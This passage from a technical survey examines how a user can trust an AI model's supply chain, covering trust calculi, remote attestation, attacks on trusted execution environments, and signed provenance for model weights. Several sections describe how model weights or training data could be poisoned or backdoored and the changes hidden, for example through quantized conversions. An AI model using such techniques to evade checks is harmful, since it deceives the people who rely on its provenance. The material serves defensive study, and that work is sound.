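Seven good results and one bad give (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). With no observations at all, the formula gives (0, 0, 1).

To pass an opinion along a chain, H *discounts* it by its own opinion of the adviser. If H's opinion of L as an adviser is (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁) and L's opinion of F is (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂), then H's resulting opinion of F is

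*b* = *b*₁*b*₂, *d* = *b*₁*d*₂, *u* = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁*u*₂.

Suppose H's opinion of L is (0.9, 0, 0.1), which corresponds to 18 good experiences and no bad ones, and L's opinion of F is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which corresponds to 16 good and 2 bad. Then *b* = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, *d* = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and *u* = 0 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. H's opinion of F is therefore (0.72, 0.09, 0.19), with less belief than L's and nearly twice the uncertainty.

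All of H's disbelief in L would become uncertainty about F. Jøsang treats a distrusted adviser as one who knows nothing, so its advice has no effect. *Matrix powers algorithms for trust evaluation in public-key infrastructures* (Dumas and Hossayni, 2011) uses a rule from earlier work in which the belief is *b*₁*b*₂ + *d*₁*d*₂, so if H distrusts L and L distrusts F, H's trust in F increases. This makes sense if L is reliably wrong, but if L knows the rule, it can raise H's trust in an accomplice by denouncing that accomplice.

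A second operation, *consensus*, merges independent opinions about the same statement by adding up the observations behind them. Independence matters as much here as it does for the two evaluators. Jøsang advises people to pass on only opinions they formed at first hand, because a recipient who hears the same opinion through two intermediaries would count it twice. Maurer similarly advises that nobody should certify a key they know only through the model's own rules.

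Applying discounting and consensus in a different order can change the result. Suppose L reports its 18 observations of F as two batches, each with 8 good and 1 bad. If H discounts each batch and then merges the results, it ends up with the equivalent of about 11 observations. If it merges first and then discounts, it gets about 8.5. Jøsang argues that only the second calculation is correct, since the first uses H's opinion of L twice. That resolves this example, but Jøsang admits that in some networks every calculation must either leave out a recommendation or use an opinion twice.

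Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, attribute the problem to the discount rule, which multiplies opinions when it should multiply evidence. Their replacement rule scales down the number of observations according to how much H trusts the adviser. If H's trust in L warranted a factor of one half, L's 16 good and 2 bad observations would count as 8 and 1, regardless of how many batches they came in. With this rule, they can compute reputations in any network without discarding information.

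### Where the numbers come from

The inputs to all of these calculi have to come from outside them. Maurer calls it a drawback that users must assign precise probabilities, and suggests letting them give ranges instead, which would yield upper and lower bounds on the conclusion. The ranges might be wide, since it's hard to see how a hospital could tell a supplier with a probability of 0.99 from one with 0.90. With four parties in series, 0.99 each gives a combined probability of 0.96, while 0.90 each gives 0.66.

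Jøsang's conversion from track records is a partial answer. It works well for failures that recur at a steady rate, but badly for sabotage. A user who had run Trivy 1,000 times without trouble before 19 March would have held the opinion (0.998, 0, 0.002) about the next run. The observations were accurate, but they were all made before anyone had tampered with the scanner.

Attempts to apply these methods directly to AI have the same gap. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) runs a network of subjective-logic opinions alongside a neural network. During training it computes an opinion of each parameter from the trustworthiness of the data that shaped it, and at run time it computes an opinion of each answer. In experiments it flagged predictions that were accurate but relied on parameters learned from corrupted data. But PaTAS does not prescribe how to obtain the opinions about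 inputs and training labels that it starts from. To apply it to H's assistant, someone would already have to know how far to trust V's judgements. Ouattara and colleagues also warn that the output is not a probability that the answer is correct.

Confidence also falls as a chain gets longer. At 0.95 per link, it drops below one half after 14 links. Richters and Peixoto (2010), in *Trust transitivity in social networks*, proved more generally that in a network where each member has only a few direct contacts, the average trust between two members falls to zero as the network grows, unless some fraction of the links carry absolute trust, a value of exactly 1. A system that covers millions of strangers therefore needs some parties that people trust without question, which is how certification authorities already work.

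Supports avoid most of this because they record which assumptions matter, not how likely each is to hold. H's shared scanner is a single point of failure whether H rates it at 0.95 or 0.9999. But H can't use supports to decide whether to check the scanner or L's key next.

### Attackers who choose their target

Multiplying probabilities treats each failure as an accident, but an attacker looks for the component that is easiest to break. Pavlovic (2008) argues in *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* that trust networks are especially vulnerable to such attacks. People tend to trust those whom others already trust, so trust concentrates in a few hubs. Random failures do little damage because they seldom hit a hub, but an attacker who targets the hubs can do great damage, even if the hubs are perfectly diligent.

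Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, asked how well any scoring rule could withstand such an attacker. They represent keys as points in a graph and certificates as arrows between them. A trust metric scores each key based on the graph, and the user accepts keys that score above a threshold. The attacker can steal a private key and sign anything with it (a *node attack*), or only persuade an honest owner to vouch for an untrustworthy key (an *edge attack*). The attacker can also suppress certificates. To be useful, the metric must accept most genuine keys.

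No metric that depends only on the shape of the certification graph can distinguish a real key from a forgery if an attacker steals every key that certifies the real one. Suppose *d* keys certify F's key. An attacker who steals all *d* can suppress their certificates for F and issue new ones for a forgery. The new graph has the same shape as the old one, with the forgery in F's place, so the metric must accept the forgery wherever it accepted F.

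Levien and Aiken's own metric comes close to this limit. It models trust as a flow from the user through the graph to the target, and the user accepts the target only if a full unit arrives. Most keys can carry at most 1/*d* of a unit, though those closest to the user can carry more. A thief with *d* − 1 stolen keys can therefore usually deliver at most (*d* − 1)/*d* of a unit, so the forgery fails except against the few users right next to a stolen key.

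A version tuned against edge attacks does even better, because the attacker has to deceive people one step further back in the chain. If each key has 10 certifiers whose own certifiers overlap moderately, a forger must steal 10 keys or deceive the owners of 50.

By this standard, a simplified version of Maurer's metric does badly. Levien and Aiken gave every arrow the same probability and drew several paths that all ran through one key. The simplified metric counted the paths as nearly independent, so stealing that key was enough to get a forgery accepted. Maurer's full model would include trust in the key's owner as an assumption in every support, which would make the bottleneck visible. But if H rated the owner at 0.95, the forgery might still clear H's threshold.

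The guarantees also depend on what the attacker can do. Levien used a flow-based metric to run Advogato, a community website. *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a blog post, argues that an attacker who controls where deceived users point their certificates can give many of them substantial capacity, and that the trust the attacker gains then grows with the square of the effort the attack takes. A commenter replied that Levien's proof still holds if the attacker can only make deceived users certify bad accounts. Both claims can be right because they assume different attackers.

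The limit on all such metrics matters more to H than the choice among them. In the example pipeline, only L certifies F's key, so *d* is 1, and whoever steals L's key can forge F's key whatever formula H uses. When Levien and Aiken wrote, about 35% of the keys in the main connected part of PGP's public key database also had just one certifier, so their metric could do little for those keys. Two more certifiers would raise F's *d* to 3, provided they had checked F's key themselves and did not store their own keys in the same place as L's, but a certificate graph does not record either condition.

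## Attestation: how a machine reports what it is running

H can verify F's signature on a file, but C loads the file on its own machines and H sees only the answers. With a certificate for C's key, H could identify who is answering, but not which software or weights produced the answer. Remote attestation addresses this by having a chip in C's machine record the software the machine started and sign the record. H then compares the record with what it expected.

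### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the applications. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the digest, called a measurement, before handing over control. A stage can't be trusted to measure itself, because a malicious version could report the genuine version's digest.

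The measurements go into a register on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software can't write to this register directly. It can only ask the chip to *extend* it:

new = hash(old, measurement).

The register starts at zero when the machine powers on. If the bootloader, kernel and model server have measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, the register passes through

*r*₁ = hash(0, *m*₁), *r*₂ = hash(*r*₁, *m*₂), *r*₃ = hash(*r*₂, *m*₃).

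If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the firmware extends the register with the malicious version's digest before any malicious code runs. The attacker can then extend the register with anything, but reaching the expected *r*₃ would require finding an input that hashes to it, which is infeasible. Loading the same components in a different order also gives a different result. Only a restart resets the register to zero.

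To get a report, H sends C a nonce, a random number that H uses only once. The TPM uses a private key that never leaves the chip to sign the register's value together with the nonce, so C can't pass off last month's report as today's. C also sends the list of individual measurements, and H recomputes the chain to see whether it ends at the signed value. Without the list, H would learn only that something had changed, which is also true after every routine update.

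Nothing measures the firmware that takes the first measurement, so H has to trust it by assumption. The record also covers only what the machine started, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running kernel leaves the register unchanged.

### What each party must be trusted for

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a general architecture for these exchanges called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work into roles, which fit the example pipeline as follows.

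| Role | In the example | What H trusts it for |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | C's machine | measuring correctly and keeping its signing key secret |
| Endorser | the chip's maker | certifying only keys that sit inside genuine chips, and building chips that work as described |
| Reference value provider | F, and whoever wrote the serving software | publishing the digests of the right files |
| Verifier | a checking service, or H itself | comparing the report with the reference values, under a sound policy |
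| Relying party | H | (H makes the decision) |

The endorser acts as a certification authority. In the logic of "speaks for", the maker signs a statement that a certain key speaks for a certain chip, and H assumes that the maker controls such statements. If H instead stored the key of one particular machine, it would trust only that machine rather than everything the maker has certified.

C can deliver its evidence in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, C sends the evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to H. In the background-check model, C gives the evidence to H, which forwards it to the verifier. In both models, H accepts the result because it trusts the verifier. H can first ask the verifier to attest to its own software, but something then has to appraise that attestation too.

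The nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after H sent the nonce. The signed measurements may date from the last restart, and the machine's state may change just after the chip signs. Birkholz and colleagues therefore leave each relying party to decide how old a report it will accept.

### Who measures whom, and in what order

*Attestation*, by Coker, Guttman and colleagues, proposed five principles for such systems. The evidence should be fresh and able to cover the whole target. The target or its owner should be able to limit what it discloses. Claims should have an explicit meaning, so that an appraiser can combine them. The mechanism that produces the evidence must itself be trustworthy. Covering the whole target conflicts with limiting disclosure, since an attacker could use a complete inventory of C's software to choose which known flaws to try.

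Freshness depends on the order of measurement, and measuring from the bottom layer upwards forces an attacker either to act very quickly or to compromise a deep layer of the system. Suppose C's kernel contains a checker that can hash a monitoring program, and the monitor inspects the running model server. An attacker has altered both the monitor and the server. If the monitor runs first, it falsely passes the server, and the attacker can restore the genuine monitor before the checker hashes it, so both results are clean. If the checker runs first, the monitor must be genuine at that point to pass. The attacker must then either corrupt the monitor in the short time before it inspects the server, or break into the kernel to corrupt the checker.

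Copland is a small language for writing down such arrangements. *Semantics, languages and tools for layered attestation* contains a short example in which a bank and its client check each other:

```
*bank: attest bank sys -> @client prove client id
```

The bank starts the exchange. A program called `attest`, running at the bank, measures the target `sys`. The arrow passes the result on, and `@client` moves the work to the client, where `prove` measures `id`. A simplified phrase for H would be:

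```
*H: @C [checker C monitor -> monitor C server -> !]
```

Here the checker measures the monitor, the monitor measures the server, and C signs the results (the exclamation mark denotes signing). *Orchestrating Layered Attestations* defines the formal meaning of every phrase as the sequence of events it produces, so an analyst can work out where in the sequence an attacker could act. Copland specifies how the individual measurements fit together but takes the measurements themselves as given, so it does not show how good the checker is.

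### Confidential computing

Measured boot leaves a large trusted base, which includes C's kernel and the administrators who can log in to the running machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) shrinks the base by having the processor isolate part of the machine from everything else on it, usually encrypting its memory as well. Intel's SGX protects a single application in a region called an enclave. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine. The processor uses a key that the manufacturer certifies to sign a report on what the protected area contained when it started.

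*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists the remaining assumptions. Users trust AMD, its firmware and a few cryptographic algorithms. They don't trust the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a shared computer), other customers, the network or the storage. In most clouds, though, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the hardware, and the design trusts it in that role.

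AI workloads need this kind of protection because, as Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference, the computation needs full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret without trusting anyone else, and the data's owner wants the same for prompts and answers. Both can get this if the weights and prompts are readable only inside protected processor and GPU memory. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider encrypts the weights, and the workload gets the key only after it proves that it is the approved software image on approved hardware. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, changing the bootloader, kernel, drivers or inference server changes the measurements, so someone has to approve the new ones before the keys are available again.

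For H, the weights are the easiest part to overlook. A server normally loads them from disk after it has started, so a report on what was present at startup may not cover them. Tinfoil, a company that runs software in TEEs, tells customers in its documentation page *Model weights* to pin the weights separately, by adding an entry for a verified copy to the configuration file. Without this step, a report could show that C runs exactly the approved server, whichever model that server had loaded.

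If C does everything properly, H's belief that C serves the weights F released has one support. It contains the chip maker, the chip, the verifier, the reference values and the serving code, and each of these is a single point of failure.

The last two are the hardest to check. A matching measurement shows that C loaded the code H expected, not that the code is correct. In October, LiteLLM's own publishing system built and released malicious code. If a reference value provider had computed its digests from that release, a machine running it would have passed attestation, and one running the previous, harmless version would have failed.

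Publishing the source code at least lets people look for such problems. On 16 September 2026 the AI company Cohere announced that its Model Vault would use confidential computing to keep customers' data hidden from Cohere. Cohere plans to open-source the full serving stack so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Until auditors have done so, customers can confirm which program is running but must rely on Cohere's description of what it does.

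### Attested training and attested tests

The same hardware can support a process claim. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, applied it to model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results. A script inside an SGX enclave trains or tests the model, hashes everything it reads and writes, and has the processor sign the result. For training, the signed statement ties the digest of the finished model to the digests of its architecture, dataset and training settings. The verifier keeps a list of the types of statement each enclave may make. With such a statement, H would no longer have to take F's word that it had trained on D by recipe R.

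Duddu and colleagues measured the time attestation adds to a job already running in an enclave, so their figures exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself. Attesting the make-up of a dataset (for example, its ratio of men to women) added 0.36% to 2.05%, attesting training added at most 0.32%, and attesting accuracy added at most 0.35%. Training the larger of their two text models took 59 hours, and attestation added about an eighth of a second.

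Attesting single answers added much more overhead, from 39% to 3,955%. The highest figure comes from a tiny model that takes less than a millisecond per answer, while the hardware signature takes about 29 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and then using it to sign each answer in software. Their table lists the resulting overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the timings beside it give 17% to 117%, so the table seems to show ratios labelled as percentages. For the image and text models, most of the remaining time is spent hashing the model again for every answer. A server that always runs the same model could hash it once.

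Their largest model had 14.7 million parameters and ran on an ordinary processor, so the experiment gives little indication of the overhead for L's base model. Attestation also does not rule out mistakes in the attested program. In an example from Duddu and colleagues, it can confirm that a training program ran, but not that the program correctly implements differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model reveals about any one person in its data. The digest of D does not show whether anyone poisoned D beforehand, either. Atlas, a framework for recording how models are made, uses this kind of hardware evidence alongside signatures.

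Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs for safety tests where the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test questions. Their protocol has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer compresses it inside one, which publishes a signed statement that the small version came from the large one.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation, then send it their material in encrypted form. The TEE runs the tests and publishes the score, bound to the digests of the model, the test code and the questions, in a transparency log (a public append-only record).
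3. When users later query the model, another TEE looks up the published record and refuses to run if the weights don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

They tried this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which at the time meant running the model without a GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model on a similar machine without an enclave cost $2.61, and an uncompressed version on a GPU cost $0.12. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares the machine without an enclave to the GPU. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. It was also about 110 times slower, at 1.84 tokens a second against 202.

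Schnabl and colleagues estimate that GPUs with built-in confidential computing would reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Compression also lowered the enclave model's score on a general-knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%.

The root of trust in this prototype is Amazon, which also runs the cloud, so the attestation does little to reassure H if its worry is that its cloud host might cheat. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. If a party requires all of them, an attacker would have to break every vendor's hardware to fake the score. But repeating the audit weakens secrecy, because every TEE holds a copy of the weights and the test questions, and breaking any one TEE is enough to leak both.

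### Weights that go only to approved machines

In H's case the relying party is the customer. When a lab lets customers run its model on their own hardware, the lab becomes the relying party, because it needs to know what the customer's machine will do with the weights. Birkholz and colleagues list this among the reference uses of attestation, and Lahiri (2026), at Microsoft, argues for it in *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*.

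The Weight Custody Manifest is a proposed open format for the rules. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported its release by the company OPAQUE in September 2026. Imran Siddique explains how it works in *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation blog post. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving software that may use them. It is signed by the model's builder and by a custodian, who runs the service that holds the decryption key.

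Suppose L lets H run its model in H's own server room:

1. H's server asks the custodian's service for the key, and the service replies with a fresh challenge.
2. The server's TEE returns an attestation that covers the challenge, its own measurements and a new temporary public key. The policy can also require evidence from the GPU.
3. The service compares this with the manifest that L and the custodian approved in advance. It ignores any other manifest the server supplies, even one with valid signatures, because otherwise an attacker could write a lenient policy and sign it.
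4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it. Someone who relays another machine's attestation gets a key they can't open.

The authorisation expires unless the server renews it, and a server that fails to renew it must stop and erase its key. Siddique warns that the example code alone can't guarantee the erasure.

Siddique ran the project's demonstration with two requests. The service released the key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version whose measurement was not on the list. Both requests used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, without protected hardware or a model, so the demonstration tests only the decision rule. The reference software also passed 91 of the project's own test cases, which didn't include cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

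According to the post, if the approved serving program has a function that exports the weights, the attested program has it too, so L has to review the code before putting its measurement on the list.

### Attacks on the hardware

Keeping the machine on the customer's premises also puts it in the hands of the party that L wants to guard against. The makers of TEEs don't claim to protect against someone who can open the computer. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that showed how cheaply such a person could defeat a TEE. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

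| Attack | What the researchers reported | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven, Birmingham) | reading and altering protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | under €50 |
| WireTap (Georgia Tech, Purdue) | reading Intel SGX memory, including attestation keys | within the $50–$1,000 range for this and Battering RAM |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue) | extracting keys from newer Intel and AMD servers, including attestation keys | under $1,000 |

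The costs come from KU Leuven, Keysight (2025) and The Hacker News (2025) respectively. The attacks exploit the same weakness in how current TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so someone who watches or redirects the traffic can learn from the repetition. KU Leuven's researchers say that limited access to the motherboard, such as maintenance staff might have, is enough and that the attack leaves no trace.

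Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the secrecy of data on one machine, because it affects people who have never used the machine as well as the data's owner. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key and use it to sign a report with any contents, and the maker's certificate for the key remains genuine. The TEE.fail researchers obtained such keys from fully updated machines. They also showed that the keys could undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, letting an attacker run AI workloads without a TEE while appearing to have one. The Hacker News reported no known use of the attack in the wild at the time.

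Intel and AMD declined to treat these attacks as security flaws. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption had never covered the first two and that it would not issue an entry for them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail then extended WireTap's passive reading to those newer processors, but Intel kept its position in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in both *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigations.

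The vendors are right that their published threat models excluded such attacks, but a hospital that had read only that its host couldn't see its data probably wouldn't have known this.

Some attacks have needed no physical access to the machine. In 2026, researchers described a flaw called Fabricked that let a malicious cloud host read and write protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, using only software and with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware. Such an attack is within the threat model. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on one generation of AMD processors that extracts the secret seed from which a chip derives its attestation keys. Whoever has the seed can sign as that chip, including as a fully updated version of it, so the chip's reports can no longer be trusted.

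After the first attacks, Intel advised relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. They can't learn this from ordinary attestation, because the maker's certificate identifies a genuine chip but not the building it is in. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for the chip's unique identifier. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the certificate. A key stolen from another server fails this check, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the other server's chip. The check added about 5 milliseconds to verification on the Intel systems Sakurai tested. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud providers.

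With this addition, H can insist that its assistant runs on a machine in C's data centre. H's trusted base then includes C's guards, maintenance contractors and hardware suppliers. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own machines. L gains much less when H runs the model itself. A certificate that H owns the server confirms that the machine is somewhere L can't prevent tampering, so L has to decide whether to trust H not to tamper with it.

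## Signed provenance, from software packages to model weights

Attestation covers what C's machine loaded, but not who assembled D, which base model F trained from, or whether anyone swapped the adapter between training and release. Software developers have tools, including in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, for signing records of a file's history, and researchers have begun to adapt them to models.

### in-toto: who may do which step

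Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, divide a pipeline into steps and have someone sign for each. The project's owner signs a *layout*, a file that lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files each step may take in and produce. Whoever carries out a step signs a *link*, a record of the command they ran and the digests of the files that went in and came out. A simplified layout for F's adapter might look like this:

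```
step           signing key           takes in                 produces
release-base   L                     -                        base
curate         F's data team         -                        D
train          F's training server   base from release-base   adapter
                                     D from curate
package        F's release engineer  adapter from train       release file
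```

H receives the release file with the layout and the links. Its software checks that F's owner key signed the layout, that the layout hasn't expired, and that every step has a link signed by a listed key. It then compares digests along the chain to check that the training server read the same D that the data team produced. A layout can also include *inspections*, commands that H runs itself, such as unpacking an archive and comparing its contents with the source.

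If someone at F's storage provider swaps D for a poisoned copy after the data team has signed for it, the digests in the two links differ and H rejects the adapter. But if the data team poisoned D before signing, every digest matches and H accepts the adapter. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* puts this sort of problem outside in-toto's goals, which do not include prescribing how people should carry out or secure a step.

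H already relied on F as a whole. In-toto splits that reliance among F's separate keys, so a thief with one key can do less. The key for a testing step would let a thief forge a pass, and the training server's key would let them substitute another adapter. Only the layout key gives control of everything, and Torres-Arias and colleagues advise owners to keep it offline because they seldom need it. An owner can also set a threshold, so that several parties must carry out the same step and report the same result. Debian, a Linux distribution, uses this for packages that independent organisations rebuild from source. A user can require that a certain number of those organisations got identical files.

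Torres-Arias and colleagues compared three real deployments of in-toto with 30 supply-chain attacks from 2010 to 2019 and concluded that the deployments could have stopped between 83% and 100% of them. They estimated which keys each attacker would have held and did not re-enact the attacks. They measured the overhead at the monitoring company Datadog, where in-toto's records took up about a fifth of the package repository and checking a package added less than 0.6 seconds. The records grow with the number of files, not their size, which suits models because a release usually consists of a few very large files.

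### SLSA: how far to believe a build record

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) concentrates on the build step. Its provenance record, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) summarises it, holds the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the digests of the dependencies, all in in-toto's format. The levels grade how hard it is to falsify that record. The original scheme of 2021 had four levels, which some recent papers still list. Version 1.0 replaced them in 2023 with three build levels, and later versions have kept these:

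| Build level | Requirement | What it takes to falsify the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a provenance record exists | very little, since nobody need have signed it |
| 2 | a hosted build platform generates and signs the record | an attack on the platform or its signing process |
| 3 | the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | a flaw in the platform itself |

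At level 3, H relies on the build platform rather than F's engineers for the accuracy of the record. H still has to compare the record with the values H expected. An accurate record of LiteLLM's October release would have named the attacker's repository as the source, but that would have helped only users who checked that field. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that SLSA also doesn't cover how a file travels from the builder to the user.

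### Sigstore: keys that last ten minutes

Sigstore does away with long-lived signing keys, which their owners can leak or forget to revoke:

1. F's release engineer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and gets a token that proves control of the account.
2. The engineer's computer creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the account, typically for 10 minutes.
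3. The computer signs the file's digest and submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
4. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry. The engineer publishes this proof with the file and throws the private key away.

Rekor's log is a Merkle tree. Rekor hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until one digest, the root, is left. To show that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring digests along the path from the entry to the root, 30 of them for a log of a billion entries. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier root could notice.

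Sigstore's public log borrows an idea from website certificates. After hackers broke into the certification authority DigiNotar in 2011, the response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where domain owners can look for certificates they never requested. These logs don't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate. Sigstore's log doesn't prevent false signatures either, so if a thief signs a file in an organization's name, someone there has to be watching the log to notice.

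Practitioners in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) complained that the public signing service couldn't handle the number of signatures their company needed, and that the log didn't work on networks cut off from the internet. A hospital with an isolated network could still check the proof that came with a file, but couldn't monitor the log.

| Tool | What a successful check shows | Whom H relies on for it |
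|---|---|---|
| in-toto | the listed key holders signed for every step, and each step's inputs match earlier outputs | the layout's author and the signer of each step |
| SLSA, level 3 | a named platform built this file from the recorded source | the build platform |
| Sigstore | someone in control of a named account signed this file and logged it | the identity provider, Fulcio, the log's operator and whoever watches the log |

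### Signing a model

Google (2023) proposed using SLSA and Sigstore for machine-learning models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argued for this in detail in their ICML position paper, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, and supplied the software. They noted that researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, and that a stranger could use one to upload a malicious model in the token owner's name. Hugging Face lets publishers sign models with long-lived keys, but fewer than 2% of its models are signed this way.

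Their library hashes every file in a model's directory, combines the digests into one and signs it through Sigstore. They suggest that hubs do this by default on upload, since the publisher has logged in anyway. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the work took this long:

| Model | Size | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
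| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

Hashing takes up nearly all of the signing time, which jumps once a model no longer fits in the machine's 240 GB of memory. The signature adds less than a second. Verifying the model also requires hashing it, after which the check takes about 6 milliseconds. The same machine took 69 minutes to save a one-terabyte file and 13 minutes to hash it.

Some publishers sign their models. NVIDIA, for example, signs those in its NGC catalogue using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that whoever serves a model still has to set up signature verification by hand. If C never verifies the signature, it gives H no assurance.

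Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that publishers commit to their training data. L would put a fingerprint of every item into a Merkle tree and publish the root. L could later prove that a particular book was in the data by revealing the path to it, or that it wasn't by showing that its place in the tree is empty. A secret key determines the places, and L mixes a random value into each fingerprint, so the proofs reveal nothing about other items. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

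A proof of absence covers only the exact item, though, so it wouldn't rule out a copy of the book with one comma changed. The scheme also doesn't force L to train on the data it committed to, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a regulator, trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof of training could close that gap.

### The file people actually run

A signature on L's weights doesn't help C if C runs a different file, as many people do when they use a quantized model. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Usually a third party converts the weights and uploads the result. L's signature doesn't verify for the new file because the bytes differ. The converter can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a converter who had planted a backdoor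 could sign it just as validly.

H could settle this by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of files in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and found a suitable file in 198 of them. None of these files recorded the environment in which the converter built it, so none met their standard for an independent rebuild.

The obstacle to reproducing converted weight files is mostly missing documentation. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that disclosed their inputs and couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, they reproduced 7 of 8 target files bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. A different value for that compiler setting gave identical files on every platform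 they tested and worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure. Without a shared setting like this, honest conversions differ slightly from one another, and someone tampering with a file could hide scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights among those differences.

H need not take quantization on trust, provided converters record a few more settings. Rebuilding the quantized model does not help if L's original weights were bad, since a faithful conversion of a backdoored model would pass.

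### Bills of materials, and who fills them in

A software bill of materials lists a product's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets, base model, training settings and weights. It usually gives identifiers and digests for the data rather than the data itself. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) calls including the data neither feasible nor desirable in many regulated settings. Anyone can enter false information, so the bill's value depends on who fills it in.

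In *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, the parties themselves sign a versioned record for each dataset, program, configuration and weight file, and digests link the weights to the data and code behind them. If someone finds a flaw in a training library, H can follow the links to see whether it affects the assistant. Safronov and colleagues say that "trusted" here doesn't mean secure, because the scheme assumes honest data providers and sound signing systems. They also leave open how to withdraw signatures once a component turns out to be bad. They compare TAIBOM with existing formats feature by feature but don't report measurements of its overhead.

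They list poisoning detection among its uses, but the digests only reveal changes made after signing. For petabyte-scale datasets they suggest signing a sample of the blocks, which can miss even those changes. If F signs a random 1% of the blocks and an intruder alters ten, the chance that the sample includes any of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the intruder can see which blocks F signed, they can avoid those blocks and the chance falls to zero.

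*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) has a program on the training machine fill in the record while a TEE protects the work. The program hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage. When the stage ends, the program signs the record with a key generated inside the TEE. The record includes digests of the input files' own records, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back to its data. The records go into an extended version of Rekor, and the next stage can check a file's history before using it.

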